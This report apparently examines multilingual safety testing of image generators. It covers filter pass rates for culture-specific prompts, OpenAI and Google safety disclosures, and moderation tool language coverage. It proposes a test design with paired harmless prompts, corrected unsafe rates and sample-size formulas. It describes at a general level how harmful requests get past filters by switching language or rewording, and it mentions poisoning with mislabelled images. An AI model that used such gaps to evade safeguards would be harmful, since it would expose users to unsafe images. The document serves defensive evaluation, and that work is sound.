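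More importantly, they didn't score the prompts from 0 to 10, so nobody knows whether people from a region would rate these scenes 0.82 points higher than outsiders, or five points higher. If the harms are as invisible to outsiders as they are meant to be in this benchmark, the difference between people could be much larger than the difference between two versions of a model trained on text about every culture. Asking a few hundred people inside and outside each region to rate the same scenes would answer this.

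### Real filters and local harm

Jang and colleagues also report that 96.3% of a sample of the culture-specific prompts got past both the prompt filter and the image filter on five open image generators. On average, 88% of the control prompts, whose harm anyone could recognize, also got past both filters. Local meanings raised the rate by only about eight points, so the 96.3% figure alone is not strong evidence of a cultural blind spot.

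Llama Guard 4, a newer filter from Meta, even blocked slightly more of the culture-specific prompts (54.4%) than of the controls (50.5%). It did worst on religious harm, where it blocked 37%. The benchmark has no controls for religious harm, so this result does not show whether the filter fails to recognise religious content or was never designed to block religious offence. If it was never designed to, training it on more symbols would change little until someone decided that such images should count as harmful.

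## Commercial image services: what their developers disclose about languages

Jang and colleagues tested open models. A researcher can run an open model with its filters off, give it an exact prompt and repeat the test a year later. None of this is possible with a commercial service that people reach through an app or an API (a connection for other software). Yet people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

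OpenAI publishes fairly detailed safety figures for its image services, and Google publishes much less. In the documents discussed below, neither company breaks down image safety by the language of the prompt.

### Why a closed service is hard to test

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists several checks on each request. A language model first checks whether the prompt violates OpenAI's policy. If the prompt passes, a second model, the monitor, checks all the text and images that go into the generator. The monitor then checks the finished image before the user sees it. If a Bengali request fails any check, the user gets no picture, and an outsider usually can't tell whether the check correctly interpreted the Bengali or only recognized what was in the image.

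Often more than one check would block the same harmful image. In the test reported in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the safeguards caught 658 harmful images. For 469 of them, either the prompt check or the image check would have been enough on its own.

The service may also change the prompt before the generator receives it, as DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 did when they translated prompts into English. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode", in which a reasoning model develops a short prompt into a detailed plan for the picture. OpenAI trained this model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. If a violent Bengali prompt produces a harmless street scene, the model may have softened the request on purpose, mistranslated it or misunderstood it, and a tester can't tell which from the picture. Thinking mode can also search the web, so the same prompt may later produce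 a different picture even if OpenAI changes nothing.

OpenAI does change its safety checks, however. In April 2026 it checked prompts with what it called safety classifiers, and by September it used language models for this step. Language models can often read many languages, so a Hindi test from May might have given quite different results in September. Version 2.6 followed in November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it. OpenAI also writes that it has "continuously improved" its safety classifier and policies, so not every change comes with a new version number.

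Outsiders also don't know which languages the generator learned from. For Images 2.5, OpenAI names three sources of training data: the public internet, business partners, and its users, trainers and researchers, but it gives no share for any language. An image generator can also be part of a language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded deep in GPT-4o, where it can use everything the model has learned. That presumably includes its languages, so knowing the languages of the image captions would not be enough to tell which languages the generator learned from.

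### OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 and 2.5

For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the majority or consensus of those judgments decided whether it counted as harmful. OpenAI then recorded which of the harmful images each safeguard would have caught. Using the same images for every safeguard avoids the problem of multiplying separately measured rates.

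| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

Thinking mode has more images because OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect enough harmful results. The two modes are almost equally safe, with harmful images getting through in 0.9% and 0.8% of attempts. But thinking mode's low rate comes mainly from producing fewer harmful images in the first place.

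OpenAI doesn't name the language of the prompts, but the counts allow a rough estimate of how much damage a language gap could do. The first row below comes from the test, and the others show what would happen if a check stopped working in some language while everything else stayed the same.

| Assumption | Harmful images shown, standard mode | Harmful images shown, thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
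| Both checks work as measured | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| The prompt check catches nothing | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| The image check catches nothing | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Neither check catches anything | 22.0% | 6.7% |

If the prompt check failed completely, the rate in standard mode would roughly triple. The same failure would raise the rate twentyfold for a service that blocks 95% of harmful prompts and has no other protection. The language of the prompt therefore matters less when a service also has a good image check.

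The estimate is probably too optimistic for some kinds of harm. A check can recognize a forged notice in Bengali as harmful only if it can read Bengali lettering. OpenAI also describes the monitor in Images 2.5 as trained to reason about the intent of the prompt, so its classification of an image may depend partly on how well it can interpret the prompt's language. Thinking mode also has to recognize a harmful request before it can make the request safe. In a language where it often missed harmful requests, the share of harmful images could rise from 6.7% back towards the 22% of standard mode.

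For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports what happened to the prompts in each category. The model has two versions, and these are selected results for the one called Sunburst:

| Kind of request | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
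| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

Sexual and hateful requests have similarly low rates in the last column, but for different reasons. The safeguards blocked nearly nine in ten of the sexual requests, while most of the hateful ones produced a safe image. If every block failed in some language, up to about 90% of the sexual requests could produce an unsafe image, compared with about 12% of the hateful ones. A weak filter in Hausa could therefore affect some kinds of harm much more than others, and a single figure for Hausa would not show the difference.

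In a language such as Hausa, the "safe image" column would also include comprehension failures, so OpenAI would need to measure comprehension alongside it.

OpenAI doesn't name a language here either, so some of its prompts may well be in languages other than English. Even so, the totals could hide a serious problem in one language. Suppose 5% of the prompts were in Hindi and 10% of those produced an unsafe image that reached the user. They would contribute 0.5 percentage points to the overall 1.09%, leaving a rate of about 0.6% for the other prompts. The Hindi rate would be about sixteen times as high, but readers couldn't tell that from the published figure.

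Some categories are too small to split by language. The percentages for extremism fit a set of 39 prompts (or a multiple of 39). A set of 39 spread over ten languages would have about four prompts in each. Even with no unsafe image in 39 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

Results from different OpenAI documents also can't be compared directly. Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image in 0.9% of attempts in the April test and 1.64% in the September test, where it served as the baseline. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It probably used different prompts or graded the images differently. Either change would make it misleading to compare an April figure for English with a September figure for Hindi.

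### Google's tests of text and images

Google markets its Gemini image models as "Nano Banana". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for Nano Banana Pro, has two tables of quality scores based on people's choices between pairs of images. It also lists the kinds of content that Google's policies prohibit and the kinds of safety tests, but gives no safety results for images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), for Nano Banana 2, follows the same pattern.

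The same is true of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026), although it does mention languages. Google tested how well the model draws text in different languages, and recommends it for "localized text rendering across several languages". Both concern the quality of the lettering. A model could spell every word on a Hindi poster correctly and still have weak safeguards against harmful requests in Hindi.

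For more on safety, Google refers readers to the documents for the language models its image models are based on, which do include a multilingual test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* lists a "Multilingual Safety" score of −1.84% compared with the previous Flash-Lite. This is presumably an improvement, because Google reports that the new model is safer overall. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* has the same kind of score for the model behind Nano Banana 2.

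These results concern the underlying language models, not the images that the Nano Banana models generate. They also show only how each model changed from an older one, so the actual level of safety is unknown. A fall of 1.84 percentage points could be a drop in unsafe answers from 3% to about 1%, or from 30% to about 28%.

A multilingual text test may still be weak evidence about images. If the language model recognizes a request for violent content in Thai, the image model built on it may also recognize a Thai request for a violent picture. But many requests that are harmful as images would be harmless as text. For example, a chatbot can safely describe a man in a green cap next to his wife, but a picture of them may be an insult in China. Image training could also have changed how the model responds to requests, and Google may use different filters for text and images.

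| Document | Image safety results | Prompt languages named in the safety tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Images 2.0 | By safeguard | None |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | By kind of harm | None |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro Image | None | None |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | None | None |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | None | None |

A company may have tested languages other than English without publishing a breakdown by language. Google mentions specialist teams that look for weaknesses, and some of their members may well have written prompts in Hindi or Spanish.

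Companies are more specific about languages when they describe quality. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, OpenAI announced "significant gains" in handling Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali text. If the model has also become better at understanding prompts in these languages, it needs new safety tests in them, because fewer harmful requests will fail through misunderstanding.

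### Seedream and Qwen-Image

ByteDance has disclosed more about the languages of its image model than OpenAI has. ByteDance trained its model, Seedream 2.0, on both Chinese and English captions, so the model's safety in Chinese probably depends much more on its safeguards than on its failing to understand harmful prompts.

*A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, compared a later version, Seedream 4.5, with Nano Banana Pro on T2ISafety. Seedream's results were safe 40% of the time and Nano Banana Pro's 52%. These figures can't be used to rank the two services against OpenAI's, because its 99% came from a test with different prompts and a different way of judging the images.

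The two services failed in different ways, and this difference is the more useful finding for languages. Nano Banana Pro tended to modify prompts to make the image safer. Seedream 4.5 tended either to block a request or to produce something very harmful when its filters missed it. The first approach depends on the model interpreting the request well enough to soften it. The second depends entirely on the filter, so if the filter is weak in some language, there is no other safeguard. A single safe rate can't show whether either service does worse outside English.

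Alibaba's Qwen-Image is easier to study because the company has released its weights. Anyone can run the generator in Chinese and English without a rewriter or a hidden filter, and compare the results prompt by prompt. Its similar quality scores in the two languages suggest that it would interpret most of the prompts correctly in both. Such a test would not show what a user gets from an Alibaba website with its own filters.

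### Which languages the moderation tools cover

Developers who build on an image model often add a ready-made moderation tool, and the documented language coverage of these tools varies a lot. Google released the first ShieldGemma in 2024 as an English model. That year, Meta listed eight languages for Llama Guard 3, the predecessor of the version tested on culture-specific prompts. In its documentation for Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft has also listed eight languages in which it specifically trained and tested the main text filters, and has warned that quality may vary in others.

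| Tool | Documented languages for text |
| --- | --- |
| ShieldGemma | English |
| Llama Guard 3 | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Improved accuracy reported in forty languages |

The two eight-language lists share six languages, all of them European. A company that serves India would find Hindi only in Meta's list and Bengali in neither. Hausa, which some of the students in Kano used in their prompts, is also missing from both.

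These lists are a poor guide to how well a filter works. Google released ShieldGemma for English, but it flagged mixed-language prompts from Ghana, Nigeria and India almost as often as their English versions. Its underlying language model had probably seen other languages in training. OpenAI's service supports German, but it missed more harmful prompts in Bavarian than in Standard German.

The lists also don't show what protects the large image services. OpenAI describes the monitor in ChatGPT Images as a special model trained for image safety, and this monitor may cover different languages from OpenAI's public moderation service. Google mentions only "safety filtering". If ShieldGemma misses a Kannada prompt in a test, that doesn't establish that Nano Banana's filters would miss it too.

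### What the results can't show about training languages

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *PC²* that GPT-based image services refused every English request for a set of politically misleading pictures, but fulfilled many of the requests after the team changed both their wording and their language. Language alone may therefore not explain the result.

Even a simple comparison of translated prompts wouldn't reveal what a service learned from. Suppose two services each show an unsafe image for 2% of the harmful prompts in Bengali. Here are invented numbers for what might be happening inside them:

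| Invented service | Prompt passes | Image shows the harm | Image passes | Unsafe image shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

If Service A understands Bengali and filters it well, while Service B has poor filters but hardly understands Bengali prompts, an outsider could see the same 2% attack success rate for both.

Measuring how well each service understands harmless Bengali prompts would help to tell the services apart, but it wouldn't reveal their training data. A service that understands Bengali might have learned from many Bengali captions. It might also have learned only from English captions, if its text encoder is a language model that reads Bengali or if it translates every prompt into English. Anyone who plotted attack success against the amount of Bengali text on the web would be guessing at the training data,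 and would not know which component the guess applied to.

An outside test can show whether a service protects speakers of two languages equally well at the time of the test, which is useful to know even if the test can't explain a difference. To find the cause, OpenAI could translate the 3,112 prompts from its April test, have fluent speakers correct the translations, and record what each safeguard does with the resulting images, as it has already done for the originals.

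## What a multilingual safety test would need

A translated version of OpenAI's 3,112 prompts would cover only the harms OpenAI had in mind. It would also need a separate check that the model understands each language, because a model that misunderstands a harmful prompt may appear safe. No public body seems to have run a multilingual safety test of image generators that solves both problems. The closest examples to learn from are tests of text models.

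### What public bodies test now

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe its second joint test in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The network gave two language models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Persian. Native speakers checked the translations, and people at the institutes judged the answers.

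Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. An answer counted as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant, so part of the gap may come from poor language skills.

The third joint test covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent pattern across the nine languages.

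Neither test covered image generation, and the network doesn't appear to be planning one that does. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's first guidance document, covers automated tests of language models but not tests of safeguards. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

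*Expanding AILuminate*, from the AI benchmark consortium MLCommons, describes a safety test in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean, Japanese and other languages, with more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and an image. However, the models under test answer in text rather than images. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) announced a first release for summer 2026, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

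Existing multilingual tests of image generators, such as LingT2I, mostly measure quality. The data company Innodata sells a benchmark of cultural fit with 50 image prompts per language.

### Choosing the languages

The number of users should come first, because a failure in Hindi can affect far more people than one in Icelandic. Three other properties help to explain the results: a language's share of the training data, its script and its distance from English. These tend to go together, which is why Kakebayashi and Mori's nine languages couldn't separate distance from other explanations. A better set would break the pattern:

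| Language | Text online | Script | Related to English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | A lot | Latin | Yes |
| Chinese | A lot | Chinese | No |
| Hindi | Moderate | Devanagari | Distantly |
| Indonesian | Moderate | Latin | No |
| Afrikaans | Little | Latin | Closely |
| Hausa | Little | Mostly Latin | No |
| Amharic | Little | Ethiopic | No |

Afrikaans and Hausa both have little text online and use Latin letters, so a difference in attack results between them would suggest that distance from English matters. Comparing Hausa with Amharic, a distant relative written in a different script, would help test the effect of script. Testers could isolate that effect better by writing the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin letters, which many Hindi speakers use when they type.

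The amount of text online is only a stand-in for training share, since the large commercial developers don't disclose theirs.

Testers should report results for each language separately. *Lingua-SafetyBench* treats English and Chinese as high-resource languages and puts German, French and Spanish in the same group as Arabic and Norwegian. The two groups had almost identical average attack success rates (39.3% and 40.0%), but the rates for individual languages ranged from 37.5% in English to 44.0% in Finnish.

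Testers also have to choose which country's standards to apply. In the second joint test, the Canadian institute used prompts in Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a copyright test, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

### Translated prompts and local ones

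Translated prompts let testers compare the same request in two languages, while prompts by native speakers add local harms, such as the temple sandals that students in India reported. If testers compared translated prompts in English with locally written prompts in Hindi, though, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the language or from the kind of harm. They can separate the two by translating in both directions:

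| Who chose the harm | English version | Hindi version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors of an English test | Original | Translation |
| People in India | Translation | Original |

Comparing versions within a row shows the effect of language, and comparing rows within a column shows the effect of who chose the harm. MLCommons already has much of the second row for its own test. Its regional partners develop prompts about local matters in English and translate each into at least one local language. MLCommons also plans to include prompts originally written in regional dialects.

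Professional translators should translate the prompts, and a second fluent reader should check for errors like the one that turned "tent" into "shop". Vij and colleagues also recommend adapting names, places and cultural references, because an English name in a Telugu prompt makes the prompt mixed-language. Adaptation can change the scene a prompt describes, so if a translator moves a street scene from London to Hyderabad, the English version should also be set in Hyderabad.

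Quality control will reduce the number of usable prompts. *Lingua-SafetyBench* started with 145,440 text-image combinations, discarded 31% of them, and corrected 18% of the rest.

The test also needs code-mixed and dialect prompts, because many people write that way. Derakhshani and colleagues tested mixed prompts by translating only half of each English prompt. This is easy to automate, but people rarely switch languages exactly halfway through. Bilingual speakers should rewrite the prompts as they would type them, and write a casual version in the standard language to control for informality.

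### A harmless partner for each harmful prompt

Each harmful prompt should have a harmless partner with the same people, objects and setting. If the harmful prompt describes a soldier attacking a farmer, the partner might describe the soldier helping the farmer carry a sack. Fluent speakers then judge whether each picture shows the people and actions described in its prompt.

One partner prompt provides three measurements:

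- If the picture matches the partner prompt, the model probably understood most of the harmful prompt too.
- If the filter blocks the partner, it has raised a false alarm.
- If the partner produces a violent picture anyway, the model adds violence that nobody asked for, as Kandinsky 2.1 did with Chinese prompts.

The partner prompt can't test whether the model can interpret the word for "attack". Raters can partly check this by looking at the pictures the model makes from the harmful prompt with the filters off. A picture of a soldier and a farmer standing side by side suggests that the model failed to interpret the verb.

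### The corrected unsafe rate

The raw unsafe rate is the number of unsafe images divided by the number of harmful prompts, with one image per prompt. The corrected rate divides by the number of prompts the model understood:

*corrected unsafe rate = unsafe images ÷ prompts the model understood*

Here is an invented example with 1,000 harmful prompts in each language:

| | English | Another language |
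| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe images | 200 | 120 |
| Prompts understood | 950 | 400 |
| Raw unsafe rate | 20% | 12% |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 21% | 30% |

English has the higher raw rate of unsafe images, but the other language looks riskier when the test counts only harmful prompts that the model understands. In that language, 30% of those prompts produce an unsafe image.

The raw rate still matters because it measures current exposure to unsafe images. If people send this model 1,000 such requests in each language today, they get 200 unsafe images in English and 120 in the other language. A school deciding whether to allow the model needs the raw rate. A developer about to install a better text encoder should use the corrected rate, which roughly estimates how often the model will produce unsafe images once it can interpret every prompt. The estimate is rough because the prompts it can't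 yet interpret may be more complicated or milder than the others.

The correction assumes that all the unsafe images came from prompts the model understood. If 5% of the misunderstood prompts also produced an unsafe image by accident, those accidents account for 30 of the 120 unsafe images in the other language, and the corrected rate falls from 30% to 90 ÷ 400, or 22.5%. The English rate hardly changes, so the two rates are then almost equal. Testers can avoid much of this problem by counting only the unsafe images from prompts whose harmless partner the model understood.

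Existing data are enough for a crude version of the calculation for Janus Pro. Derakhshani and colleagues scored how well the model followed long, harmless prompts at 0.84 in English, 0.50 in Chinese and 0.12 in Hindi. In the Chinese experiment by Leng and colleagues, its unsafe score was about 0.6 in English and 0.20 in Chinese. Dividing the unsafe scores by the prompt-following scores gives about 0.71 for English and 0.40 for Chinese.

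So English would still be the worse of the two, and poor comprehension would explain only part of the drop in Chinese. The two studies used different prompts, and a comprehension score of 0.50 doesn't mean the model understood exactly half of them. But the example shows the correction doesn't always reverse the ranking.

Nobody seems to have published an unsafe score for Janus Pro in Hindi. If the score were 0.08, the corrected rate would be 0.67, nearly as high as in English. But the corrected rate would be very uncertain, because it would be 0.89 if the true comprehension rate were 0.09 and 0.53 if it were 0.15. For languages that a model barely understands, reporting the low comprehension rate is more informative than relying on the corrected rate.

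Comprehension may matter less for the best current generators in major languages. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) compared 18 image models on 1,000 prompts in Chinese and in English, and the models fell into the same five quality tiers in both languages. Only a few closely ranked models changed places. For example, GPT Image 1.5 narrowly beat Google's Nano Banana 2.0 in English but not in Chinese.

### Separate results for the generator, the filter and the whole system

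Testers should run the same prompts three times: through the generator with all filters off, through the prompt filter alone, and through the whole system. The results lead to different repairs. If the filter misses many Hausa prompts, its developer can add Hausa examples. If the generator readily produces unsafe images from Hausa prompts, a better filter won't stop people who run an open version without it. Only the whole-system result shows what users of a service see.

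Testers must measure comprehension with the safety filters turned off. Otherwise, if a filter wrongly blocked the harmless prompt in a pair, the generator would appear to have misunderstood it. Outside testers who can't turn off a commercial service's filters should at least record refusals separately from images that don't match the prompt.

The test also has to count false alarms, because a filter that blocked every prompt in Hausa would never miss a harmful one. *Lingua-SafetyBench* reports a less extreme case among models that read images and answer in text. Google's Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 32.7% of the harmful requests in English and Chinese and 27.1% in the eight other languages, but it also refused more of the harmless requests in those eight languages (5.3%, compared with 2.0% in English and Chinese). A test with only harmful requests would make the model look simply safer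 in the other eight languages.

### Who judges the pictures

An image classifier can process thousands of pictures, but its error rates can differ between prompt languages even if it receives only the pictures. This is because a Hindi prompt may produce pictures with different clothes, symbols and lettering.

Even a small difference in the classifier's false alarm rate between languages can make a model look less safe in one language when it isn't. Suppose that 10% of the pictures are unsafe in both English and Hindi, and the classifier catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the safe pictures in English and 5% in Hindi, the measured unsafe rates will be 9.9% and 13.5%. People therefore have to check a random sample of its decisions in every language.

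The accuracy of automated text judges can vary widely. In the second joint test, the language model used as judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and more than 5% in six of the ten languages overall. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. In the third test, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language. *Lingua-SafetyBench* got better results with GPT-5, which agreed with people on 91.4% of answers in Finnish and 95.8% in English.

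Simple agreement can be misleading when unsafe pictures are rare. If 10% of the pictures are unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe agrees with people 90% of the time. Testers should also report a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study of Indian languages in which kappa between people and language models averaged only 0.31 when the models scored single answers. It was significantly lower in Bengali and Odia. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* notes that machine evaluators don't cover many African languages well enough for its benchmark.

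When generated images contain text, a safety test needs a judge that can read it. Testers usually use text-recognition software or models that interpret images, and *WeGenBench* (2026) warns that its scores for lettering depend on how good those tools are. Most models in that benchmark drew Chinese characters slightly better than English words, probably because the Chinese texts were shorter. Testers should therefore keep the texts about equally long across languages. They should also have native speakers judge whether the lettering is readable and whether the message is harmful.

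At least three raters from the chosen country should judge each picture in the human-checked sample without first seeing the classifier's verdict. After feedback on the previous test, the organizers of the third joint test put the automated verdicts on a separate sheet so that raters wouldn't see them first.

Raters will still disagree, and MLCommons argues that a single "safe" or "unsafe" label hides how much. Testers should publish the individual votes, because a picture that all three raters call unsafe is a different result from one that splits them two to one. A low kappa, which indicates low agreement between raters, may be due to unclear instructions or to real disagreement about the harm among people in the country.

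Raters also need a label for pictures that don't match the prompt. During the second joint test, the institutes had to add a "not applicable" label, and Vij and colleagues recommend further labels for gibberish and irrelevant answers.

### How many prompts

Suppose the true unsafe rate is 10% in English and 15% in Hindi. A common standard is 80% power, which means that the test would detect such a difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the prompts in the two languages are unrelated, the number needed per language is

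*n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. With 0.10 and 0.15, the result is about 685 independent prompts per language.

Extra images from the same prompt are a poor substitute for extra prompts. Five images from each of 137 prompts make 685 images, but if images from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as about 228 images from different prompts.

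Translated prompts come in pairs, and pairing can reduce the number needed. If a prompt produces an unsafe image in both languages, or in neither, it tells us nothing about which language is riskier. The comparison depends on the prompts with different results in the two languages. If *d* is their share, the number of pairs needed is

*n = (1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − (p₂ − p₁)²))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

| Share of prompts with different results | Pairs needed |
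| --- | --- |
| 22% (results unrelated) | about 690 |
| 15% | about 470 |
| 10% | about 310 |
| 7% | about 220 |

Pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed if the results in the two languages are unrelated, but it cuts the number by more than half if only 10% of prompts have different results. Testers won't know this percentage beforehand, so they should run a small pilot or plan for about 690 prompts. Pairing should help most with prompt filters. For example, translating the code-mixed prompts in PLACES changed ShieldGemma's classification of only 3.7% of them.

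Two other factors increase the number of prompts needed. If a model understands only 40% of the prompts in a language, a tester needs about 1,700 prompts to get 685 that it understood. Comparing nine languages with English also gives nine chances of a false alarm, and a strict correction for this raises the requirement from 685 understood prompts per language to about 1,140.

By this measure, existing tests are small:

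| Test | Prompts or tasks per language | Difference it can reliably detect, without pairing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second joint test, all harms | up to 699 | 10% against 15% |
| Second joint test, most single harms | 100 | 10% against 25% |
| Third joint test | 156 | 40% against 56% |
| Innodata, image prompts | 50 | 10% against 33% |

Seah and colleagues acknowledge that having only 156 tasks made it hard to reach statistically significant findings. The results reported for each joint test also came from a single run, although a model can respond differently when given the same prompt again.

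Even a test large enough for one model will need repeating as models change. *Lingua-SafetyBench* compared three generations of Alibaba's Qwen models that read images. The models became safer overall, but when the harm was in the text of the request, the gap separating English and Chinese from the eight other languages grew from 2.5 to 7.0 to 11.9 percentage points.

### An experiment to isolate the training language

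To isolate the effect of a language's share of the training data, researchers would have to train models that differ only in the language of their captions.

Two existing experiments come close to this design. *MONET* (2026) captioned the same images with four different programs and trained five image generators, one on each set of captions and one on a mixture. The captions varied only in style, not language, and this was enough to make a difference, so captions in different languages would have to match in length and detail.

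In *Centurio*, Geigle, Schneider and colleagues (2025) did vary the training language, but in models that read images and answer in text. They kept the architecture and the amount of data fixed, and machine-translated part of the English data into 99 other languages. One comparison was between training on English captions only and training on captions that were half English and half translated. With the mixed captions, the average score across tasks rose from 33.3 to 39.5 for a group of languages with little text online, while the English score fell only from 55.2 to 54.9.

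With half the captions translated, each of the 99 languages made up only about 0.5% of the total, or roughly 6,600 captions. Raising the translated share from 50% to 99% brought no further benefit. An experiment with image generators should therefore include very small shares, because comparing only 25%, 50% and 75% could miss most of the effect.

Hindi would be a practical choice because Derakhshani and colleagues have published English and Hindi captions for the same images. They removed images that a classifier flagged as sexual, so the experiment would be more informative about violence than about sexual content. The Hindi captions are machine translations, which helps here because they describe the same things as the English ones. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) found that captions written separately in seven languages, by people or models,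 differ in content. A later experiment could use captions by Hindi speakers to see how much those differences matter.

The plan could look like this:

| Text encoder, kept fixed | Share of captions in Hindi |
| --- | --- |
| Trained on English | 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% |
| Trained on many languages | 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% |

Researchers would train every model on the same images, the same number of times. The two encoders should have the same architecture and differ only in the language of their training text, so researchers would probably have to train them specifically for the test. Varying the encoder and the captions separately would show how far one can compensate for the other.

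The researchers would then test each model with the paired harmful and harmless prompts in Hindi and English. If Hindi captions only improve comprehension, a larger share of them should raise the raw unsafe rate in Hindi but leave the corrected rate about the same. If the corrected rate changes too, the captions affect more than comprehension. Poisoning each model with the same mislabelled pictures would also show whether training on more Hindi captions makes a model harder to attack in Hindi.

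Training each of the eight combinations five times would take 40 runs. If each run took as long as one in *No Safe Dose*, the experiment on unsafe training images, all 40 would take about 4,800 hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to train the encoders. If results varied as much between identical runs as they did in that experiment, five runs per combination could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points in the unsafe rate.

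Prompt filters need their own experiment because they are trained on different data. Researchers could repeat Kim and colleagues' training experiment with harder test prompts and with Hindi instead of dialect.
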